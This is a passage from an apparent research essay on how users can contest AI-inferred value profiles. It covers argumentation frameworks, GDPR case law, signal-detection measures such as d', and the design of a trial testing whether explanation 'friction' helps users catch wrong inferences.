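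Commercial chatbots have offered simpler controls, such as the option to read and delete stored memories. Monteiro and colleagues, who consulted pages from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in April 2026, regard this option as necessary but insufficient. If Alice deletes the memory that she requested sick leave, she removes accurate information but still can't reply that she felt no pressure to work while she was ill. They add that consumer products usually offer one general opt-out, which doesn't distinguish between a false claim and a true one that the user wants to keep private.

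### What should be enough to overturn an inference

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways an automated decision can be wrong. It can be wrong about the person, as when a bank refuses someone who would have repaid the loan, or wrong about what the available information supports. When that information is incomplete, a decision can be supported by it and still be wrong about the person.

The same is true of values. A model that gives P14 a low score for nature may have interpreted his chats correctly if he rarely mentioned the subject. He shouldn't have to find a flaw in its reasoning before he can tell it that nature matters a great deal to him. Freiesleben and colleagues call this kind of new information overruling evidence. They point out that in loan disputes it reverses the usual roles, because the applicant has to explain why it should count.

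Conflicting predictions can reveal errors that a user couldn't prove. Suppose ten equally good models read P10's chats, and six conclude that avoiding shame matters to her while four conclude that it doesn't. The chats can support only one of these conclusions, so at least four of the ten models are wrong about what the chats support. A company that picked one of them at random would have at least a 40% chance of picking a wrong one. Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general rule:

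chance of error ≥ the smaller of the two shares

The rule gives only a minimum. If all ten models treat silence as indifference, they will agree about P6, the smaller share will be zero, and all ten may be wrong. So while disagreement among the models is a good reason to withdraw an inference, the system should not reject a user's objection just because the models agree.

Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to test a system with different inputs. For example, if removing the kebab left P1's wealth score at 2, he would know to object to something else.

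Leofante and colleagues distinguish between objections to one result, to the reasoning that led to it, and to the model as a whole. P10 disputed her score of 6, and she could also dispute the model's step from embarrassment to public image. P12 had the same complaint in a study of only 20 participants, so correcting their two profiles would not fix the cause. The developer should examine how the model handles shame for everyone, including users who never complained.

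To organise such disputes, Leofante and colleagues recommend computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents claims and the attacks between them, with rules for deciding which claims stand. Under one simple rule, a claim stands if every claim that attacks it has been defeated by another claim that stands. An invented exchange with P10 could run like this:

| Claim | What it attacks | Does the inference stand now? |
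|---|---|---|
| 1. Never being shamed matters greatly to her | – | Yes |
| 2. Her embarrassment is private | Claim 1 | No |
| 3. She worries about disappointing people | Claim 2 | Yes |
| 4. She worries about hurting them, not about what they think of her | Claim 3 | No |

The record shows which claim decided the matter, and adding a claim changes the outcome without another run of the language model. But somebody still has to decide whether claim 4 answers claim 3. The rule also favours whoever argues last, and a language model can keep replying after P10 gets tired.

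Leofante and colleagues' position paper contains no evidence from users. It lists persuasion among the uses of computational argumentation, and this includes choosing the arguments most likely to change someone's mind. A system that applied those methods to people's objections could affect many users the way a single paragraph affected P6. It would be safer to let the system ask one clarifying question about a disputed value and then accept the answer.

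People may also want more than a better argument. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes and asked them to imagine that a system had flagged them for illegal holiday rentals. The system was designed for Amsterdam but never put into use. The interviewees wanted help understanding the decision, clarity about who was responsible, and support in disputing it, some of it from other people in the same position.

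A wrong entry in a chatbot's profile is less serious than an accusation of illegal renting, so fewer users will want a long process to dispute it. Some will still need to reach a person who can act on their complaint. P10 and P12 might have pressed their objections harder if they had known about each other.

### Who has the last word

The strongest reason to let people decide what their profiles contain is that their own considered view is the best available standard for judging whether a profile is right. They also have to live with an assistant that acts on the profile.

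People can still be wrong about themselves. P2 and P17 had misunderstood questions, and P6 thought people sometimes answer surveys in a way that makes them feel better. A system may correctly detect that someone who rates wealth at 2 often talks about getting rich. It can point this out once, show her the messages and ask whether she wants to change anything. If she declines, her answer should stand. She may be wrong, but a system that overrules people whenever its evidence looks strong will also overrule some who are right, and it can't reliably tell who they are.

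How much weight her corrections should get also depends on what the profile is used for. When it only helps an assistant serve her, most of the harm from a mistake falls on her, and she has little reason to lie. But a job applicant has an obvious reason to lower her score for wanting power over people. An employer would do better to leave the profile out of the decision than to ignore her corrections, since it can trust neither the inference nor the edit.

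A system that gives people the final say over their profile must decide which of their answers counts as final. P6 gave a 5, then agreed with the model's 2. If the system keeps only the 2, it records its own influence as his opinion. It should also keep the 5 and show him both numbers, without the explanation, when he returns some weeks later. If he still prefers the 2, it is probably his own view.

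People should also be able to revise their corrections. Yun and colleagues warn that a profile may limit people's growth if they accept its summary of them as true. A correction that can't be changed could do the same to someone who made it at 23 and is now 35. The system can show the date of each correction and let her revise it at any time.

Yun and colleagues also point out that chats contain information about people who never agreed to take part. P8 talked about her mother's politics, and P14 about his roommate's habits. A model can infer what these people value too, but they can't see or correct the inferences. P8 can't speak for her mother as she can for herself. The system therefore shouldn't build value profiles of people who only appear in someone else's chats.

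### What European law provides

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected and incomplete data completed, for example by adding a statement of their own. Whether this helps with an inferred value depends on whether the inference is personal data and on what counts as inaccurate.

In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland wanted to see his exam script. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, because the term covers opinions and assessments of a person as well as facts. By the same reasoning, a value that a company infers about an identifiable user is very likely to be that user's personal data.

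But the Court also held that accuracy depends on the purpose for which the data was collected. Nowak couldn't use the right of correction to replace his wrong answers, since the script was supposed to show what he knew at the time. He could have complained if someone had mixed up the scripts, or if the comments didn't record what the examiner thought. A company might argue that P10's 6 accurately records what its model inferred. P10 could reply that the profile is meant to describe her and does so wrongly. *Nowak* doesn't settle who would win. Even if she lost, she could argue that the profile is incomplete without her statement.

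In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula wouldn't be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

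This right applies to automated decisions that have legal effects or affect a person in a similarly significant way. The order of someone's film suggestions is unlikely to qualify, but a lender's or employer's use of a value profile might. Freiesleben and colleagues note that the Court interpreted "decision" broadly in a 2023 case about credit scores. They also argue that the GDPR may already entitle people who contest a decision to test the system with other inputs and to learn how much equally good models disagree. The Court has not confirmed this reading in either *Nowak* or *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

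P8's mother also has rights over data about herself, if the company can identify her. She is unlikely to use them, because nobody has told her that her political views appear in her daughter's chats.

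## Testing whether users push back when they should

Adding friction to explanations will probably lead users to object more, but they can object to right inferences as well as wrong ones. A company may therefore be wrong to report the increase as a success. Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no claims about a user, such as "tradition matters more to her than most things", and 30 of them are wrong. The table gives invented figures for her responses to explanations with and without friction.

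| | Without friction | With friction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong inferences she rejects (of 30) | 9 | 18 |
| Right inferences she rejects (of 70) | 7 | 21 |
| All objections | 16 | 39 |
| Share of objections that are justified | 56% | 46% |
| Errors left if each rejection reverses the claim | 28 | 33 |

With friction, she objects more than twice as often and catches twice as many wrong inferences. But if the system reverses every claim she rejects, her profile ends up with 33 errors, from the 12 wrong claims she missed and the 21 right ones she rejected. It would have had 28 errors without friction, and 30 if nobody had asked her.

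The outcome is different if the system deletes rejected claims. She keeps 84 claims without friction, 25% of them wrong, and 61 with friction, 20% of them wrong. Friction then makes the profile more accurate but about a quarter smaller. An evaluator therefore has to know what the system does with rejected claims before deciding whether more rejections are better.

### Telling wrong from right, and being quick to object

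The hit rate is the share of wrong inferences that a user rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of right inferences that she rejects. In the example, friction raises the hit rate from 30% to 60% and the false alarm rate from 10% to 30%. An evaluator can find out whether she has become better at telling wrong inferences from right ones by combining the two rates into d' ("d prime"), a measure psychologists use for how well people detect a signal among noise.

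The measure assumes that every inference gives the user some feeling that it is off. Wrong inferences produce a stronger feeling on average, but the two kinds overlap, so she sets a threshold and rejects whatever exceeds it. If the feelings for each kind follow bell curves of the same width, d' is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

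The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 30% becomes −0.524 and 10% becomes −1.282. For the example, this gives

without friction: −0.524 − (−1.282) = 0.76

with friction: 0.253 − (−0.524) = 0.78

A d' of 0 would mean that she rejects right and wrong inferences equally often. At 0.76, if she compared a random wrong inference with a random right one, the wrong one would seem more suspicious to her about 70% of the time. At 0.78 it would be 71%, so friction has hardly improved her ability to tell them apart and has mainly lowered her threshold for rejecting an inference. If friction had improved that ability, she might have caught the same 18 wrong inferences while still rejecting only 7 right ones. Her d' would then be 1.53, and the profile would have 19 errors.

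A lower threshold for rejecting inferences can still be worthwhile. Friction made her reject 9 more wrong inferences and 14 more right ones, so it reduces total harm if accepting a wrong inference is more than 14/9 (about 1.6) times as harmful as rejecting a right one. However, a company might get the same effect by telling users to be suspicious, which takes users less time than reading contrasts and snippets.

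With real data, a user who never rejects a right inference has a false alarm rate of zero, for which z is infinite. One common fix is to add half a rejection to each count and one to each total. Another is to fit a probit regression to everyone's decisions at once:

z(chance of rejecting) = a + b × wrong + c × friction + e × wrong × friction

Here "wrong" and "friction" are each 1 or 0. The coefficient b is d' without friction, and e is how much friction changes d'. In the example, c is 0.76 and e is 0.02. An evaluator who looked only at c would conclude that friction had a large effect, but wouldn't learn that the effect was on the threshold.

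### More accurate decisions without better error detection

People can also become more accurate by objecting less. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. All had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Three automotive experts had determined the right answers, so participants were judging facts rather than their own values.

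All four groups of 60 people saw advice from GPT-5.1, which was right for 75% of the cars. One group saw only the advice. The second also saw the model's conclusions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, the third also saw explanations, and the fourth saw all of these. The d' values in the table are calculated from the published rates, counting a rejection of wrong advice as a hit.

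| Shown with the overall advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% | 0.31 |
| Separate advice from photographs and specifications | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% | 0.24 |
| Explanation | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% | 0.33 |
| Both | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% | 0.38 |

Mishra and colleagues use "appropriate reliance" to mean the share of correct decisions, which rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. Yet the people who saw the most information caught fewer of the AI's mistakes than those who saw the least. They did better because they followed the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. Someone who accepted all the advice without looking at the cars would have scored 75%, more than any group.

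Mishra and colleagues conclude that the groups differed in how often they followed the AI, not in how well they told right advice from wrong. The small rise in d' from 0.31 to 0.38 fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it. Treating every decision as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −0.20 to +0.34, so a modest improvement is still possible.

Across all four groups, people overrode the AI in 30.5% of decisions. They rejected right advice in 20.8% and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to fix one. This is partly because the AI was right three times out of four, so people who overrode it at random would have introduced three errors for each one they fixed. The participants' d' of about 0.3 means they did somewhat better than that.

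Showing the separate advice affected people's decisions mainly when the assessments from the photographs and the specifications agreed. In those cases, seeing the agreement raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, and lowered the rate at which they caught wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. The agreement was no evidence that the AI was right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the two assessments agreed. When the assessments disagreed, showing the disagreement had almost no effect.

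A value profile could mislead people in the same way. Suppose P10 saw that two runs of the model, one on her messages about work and the other on her messages about friends, had both produced the inference that she guards her public image. She might take this as confirmation, although both runs could have misclassified private embarrassment as concern about her image. The experiment doesn't test friction itself, since the extra advice and explanations didn't require people to do anything more. But it shows why a designer who adds snippets or rival readings can't judge them by overall accuracy.

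### What the usual measures count

Researchers have no agreed way to measure appropriate reliance (accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong). Raees and Papangelis found three approaches in the 22 experiments they reviewed. Ten experiments took what they call the traditional view and measured over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice). Over-reliance is one minus the hit rate, and under-reliance is the false alarm rate.

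Another ten used the appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. It requires people to decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards, and it looks only at cases where they and the AI start out on different sides:

relative AI reliance = switched to right advice / all cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = kept own right answer / all cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong

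Suppose someone judging car prices starts out wrong in 20 cases where the AI is right, and switches to the AI's answer in 12 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 60%. She also starts out right in 10 cases where the AI is wrong, and keeps her answer in 4, so her relative self-reliance is 40%. Cases in which she would have agreed with the AI anyway don't count, because it's hard to tell from them whether the AI influenced her. Mishra and colleagues' participants decided only once, with the advice already on the screen, so nobody can calculate these two measures for them.

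The remaining two experiments used the dominance view, which measures whether the technology's influence on people's decisions was beneficial or harmful. It includes cases that the appropriateness view leaves out, such as when a person who was right received correct advice and still changed to a wrong answer.

| Measure | What it shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Number of objections | How often users disagree | Whether the objections are justified |
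| Correct final decisions | How often the outcome is right | Blind acceptance of a mostly accurate system |
| Over-reliance and under-reliance | Both kinds of mistake | Agreement that the system didn't cause |
| Relative AI reliance and self-reliance | How people resolve disagreements | Cases where both began right or both wrong |
| d' with the threshold | Discrimination, and readiness to reject | The harm done by each kind of mistake |

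Sixteen of the 22 experiments reported the accuracy of final decisions, and many asked participants how much they trusted the system. Raees and Papangelis warn that trust doesn't show whether reliance was appropriate, because people may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. Sun similarly distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (how coherent and understandable people find it) from its utility (whether it helps them reach their goal). Asking users how convincing they find a rationale measures its plausibility.

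For inferred values, an evaluator should report the hit rate, the false alarm rate, d' and the number of errors left in the profile. The first three measure the users' judgement, while the number of remaining errors shows the outcome for them. All four require knowing which inferences were wrong.

### When an explanation changes the answer key

A user's report of her own values may change after she reads an explanation, as P6's change of mind showed, whereas an expert's valuation of a car stays the same after a buyer reads one.

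This can make a persuasive system look as though it sharpens people's judgement. In the opening example, the user without friction accepts 21 of the 30 wrong inferences. Suppose the explanations convince her so thoroughly that, when she fills in a questionnaire afterwards, her answers match 10 of those 21. An evaluator who used the new questionnaire as the standard would count only 20 wrong inferences, of which she rejected 9, and 80 right ones, of which she rejected 7:

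| | Standard from before she read the explanations | Standard from afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 9/30 = 30% | 9/20 = 45% |
| False alarm rate | 7/70 = 10% | 7/80 = 9% |
| d' | 0.76 | 1.23 |

Her decisions are the same in both columns. The apparent gain in d' comes entirely from the claims she gave in to.

Using only the earlier questionnaire as the standard also causes a problem. If a user's first answers are right by definition, she can never start out wrong. Relative AI reliance then has no cases to count, and every move towards the model counts as a mistake. P2 had misread questions about leadership, and an evaluator using this standard would mark her down for correcting her answers. The evaluator needs some evidence that doesn't come from the user at a single moment.

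### Measuring values before, after and from outside

The simplest safeguard is to have people complete the questionnaire before they see any inference, and again some weeks later without the explanations in view. At the start, researchers should also ask people to put ambiguous items into their own words, to clear up misreadings like P2's. A later change in someone's answers is then less likely to come from correcting a misunderstanding.

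People's answers also move for reasons that have nothing to do with the explanation. Yun and colleagues' participants sometimes mentioned that recent news or talks with family and friends had influenced their answers. Extreme answers tend to become less extreme on a second attempt as well. If P14 gave nature a 6 on a good day, he may give it a 5 next month, which would bring him closer to the model's 2 even if he had never seen it. A comparison group that answers twice but reads no explanations shows how much of this to expect:

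persuasion = shift towards the model among readers − shift towards the model in the comparison group

If readers move an average of 0.9 points towards the model's wrong scores and the comparison group moves 0.3, the explanations account for about 0.6 points of that movement.

Friends or relatives can fill in the questionnaire about the user, rating how similar she is to the person in each item. The explanation won't have influenced their ratings, provided nobody shows them the profile. If P10 had changed her own rating from 3 to 6 after reading the model's argument while two friends still gave her a 3, an evaluator would have reason to suspect persuasion. But friends see only what she does around other people, so they might notice her people-pleasing, know nothing about her private embarrassment and make the same mistake as the model. Their ratings are therefore most useful when they differ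 from the model's. The evaluator needs the user's consent before asking friends or relatives.

Behaviour is another possible standard. Yun and colleagues suggest it mainly for studies of robots, where researchers might observe how people allocate resources or seek help. In a trial with chatbots, participants could divide a small bonus between themselves and several charities. A single donation, like a single commute, is weak evidence of a person's values, and P9 cared about nature without doing much for it. Group averages are more informative. If people who read a false claim that nature matters little to them give less to conservation on average than people who didn't read it, the claim has influenced what they do as well as what they say.

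### Planting false inferences

An evaluator can also insert some errors deliberately, and so know in advance that those inferences are wrong. Yun and colleagues did something similar when they showed participants a chart of their own values beside an inverted version, without saying which was which. Inverted charts are fairly easy to spot, but a test of friction needs wrong claims as believable as the system's ordinary mistakes.

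To plant an error, the evaluator picks an item that the participant answered nearly the same way twice, a week apart, before seeing any inference. A language model then writes a rationale for a score at least three points away from those answers, using only the participant's real messages. The planted errors can copy the mistakes that the model made about P1, P6, P10 and P19, such as treating a missing topic as indifference or a joke as a serious statement.

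The evaluator knows what is wrong with each planted claim, so she can check whether a participant's objection identifies the flaw. A participant who rejects a claim because "I was joking" has found the flaw if the message behind it was a joke. A participant who rejects it because it sounds unflattering may be right by luck. The planted claims should therefore be about as flattering as the true ones, so that participants can't catch them by rejecting whatever they dislike.

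Planting false claims about people's characters is a form of deception. People have believed even random readings of their feelings, so some will believe these too. Participants should agree beforehand to see some deliberately wrong inferences, and the evaluator should leave out religion, health, politics and anything else that could cause distress. Afterwards she should go through every planted claim with them, explain how she produced it and show them their original answers.

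This debriefing conflicts with the plan to measure persuasion weeks later. It would be hard to justify leaving people with a false belief about themselves for a month to see whether it lasts. A reasonable compromise is to ask about the planted items again at the end of the session, debrief everyone immediately, and use the later questionnaire to check whether the debriefing worked. Researchers can still study longer-term persuasion using the system's unplanned mistakes, since participants would encounter those in an ordinary product anyway.

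Warning people that some claims are false will make them more suspicious than ordinary users. Every group gets the same warning, so comparisons between groups remain fair, but participants may catch a larger share of the false claims than users of a real product would.

### A trial of each ingredient

To test the three ingredients separately and together, a trial could randomly assign participants to one of six groups:

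| Group | What participants see with each inferred value |
|---|---|
| No rationale | The claim and score only |
| Plain rationale | A fluent paragraph supporting the claim |
| Contrast | The paragraph rewritten to argue against the strongest rival reading |
| Uncertainty | The plain paragraph, a percentage and the reason for doubt |
| Snippets | The plain paragraph and the messages it rests on, in full |
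| All three | The contrast, the uncertainty and the snippets |

Comparing each ingredient with the plain rationale shows what that ingredient adds. The group without a rationale shows whether people would be better off with no explanation. Explanations should be as similar in length as possible, because longer ones can raise confidence by themselves.

Each participant would judge 20 inferences, 14 that match their earlier answers and 6 that are planted errors. The same rules have to produce the explanations for both kinds. If every planted error carried a low percentage, the trial's design would favor the uncertainty group. The evaluator should therefore run a pilot to measure how well the system's confidence separates its real mistakes from its correct inferences, then set the percentages in the trial so that they separate planted errors from correct inferences equally well. She should also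 record whether the alternative reading in each contrast was correct, since the task is harder for a user who sees two wrong readings.

The main outcome would be d'. The trial should also record the threshold, the errors left in each profile, the reasons people give, the shift in their self-reports, and the time they take.

Estimating a rough sample size requires choosing the smallest improvement worth detecting. A gain of 0.3 in d' would raise the score of the user in the opening example from 0.76 to 1.06. If she still rejected 10% of correct inferences, she would catch 41% of the wrong ones instead of 30%, or about three more out of 30.

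The sample size also depends on how much d' varies between participants. Part of the variation is noise, because nobody can show their ability precisely in 20 judgements. For a hit rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 10%, the noise has a variance of roughly

0.21 / (6 × 0.348²) + 0.09 / (14 × 0.175²) = 0.50

The numerators are each rate times one minus itself, and the squared numbers are the heights of the bell curve at the two z values. If people's true ability also varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, that adds 0.25, for a total of 0.75. With five comparisons against the plain rationale, the evaluator should demand stronger evidence from each one, at the 1% level and not the usual 5%. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.3, each group needs

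n = 2 × (2.58 + 0.84)² × 0.75 / 0.3² ≈ 195

That makes 1,170 people in six groups, before allowing for dropouts. With 60 people per group, as in the experiment on car prices, even a single comparison at the 5% level could reliably detect only a gain of about 0.44 or more. All these figures rest on guesses about how people judge claims about themselves, so the evaluator should replace those guesses with results from a pilot.

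The trial would be expensive. Yun and colleagues paid each participant about $84 for the chats and the interview, and at that rate payments alone would total roughly $98,000. Using people's existing chat histories, as Monteiro and colleagues did, would save a month of texting. The evaluator could also begin with three groups: no rationale, a plain rationale, and all three ingredients. With two comparisons, she would need about 160 people per group, or 480 in total. If the combination helped, she could then test the ingredients separately.

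### Results that would count against friction

The clearest evidence against the proposal would be if people who see all three ingredients rejected more inferences than people who see a plain rationale, but had no higher d'. That would mean friction had made them more suspicious without helping them find the errors. Friction might still be defensible for inferences that do serious harm when they are wrong, though a plain warning would be a simpler way to make people suspicious.

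Failing to find a significant difference wouldn't be enough, because the trial might have missed one. With 195 people per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.17 on either side of the observed difference. If the observed gain were 0.05, the interval would run from −0.12 to 0.22 and exclude the improvement of 0.3 that the evaluator had decided was worth having. She should set that figure before the trial starts, so that nobody can lower it afterwards to avoid rejecting the design.

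Friction would also have failed if people shown no rationale were better at telling correct claims from incorrect ones than people shown all three ingredients. In that case, the company should show the claim, let users respond to it, and give the explanation only to those who ask.

The self-reports could reveal a failure that counting rejections alone would miss. People who see all three ingredients might reject more of the planted errors, but those who accept an error might move further towards it than people who read the plain rationale. They may feel that they have checked the claim properly because they considered a rival reading, a percentage and their own words. In that case, friction would protect most users but make the remaining errors harder to undo.
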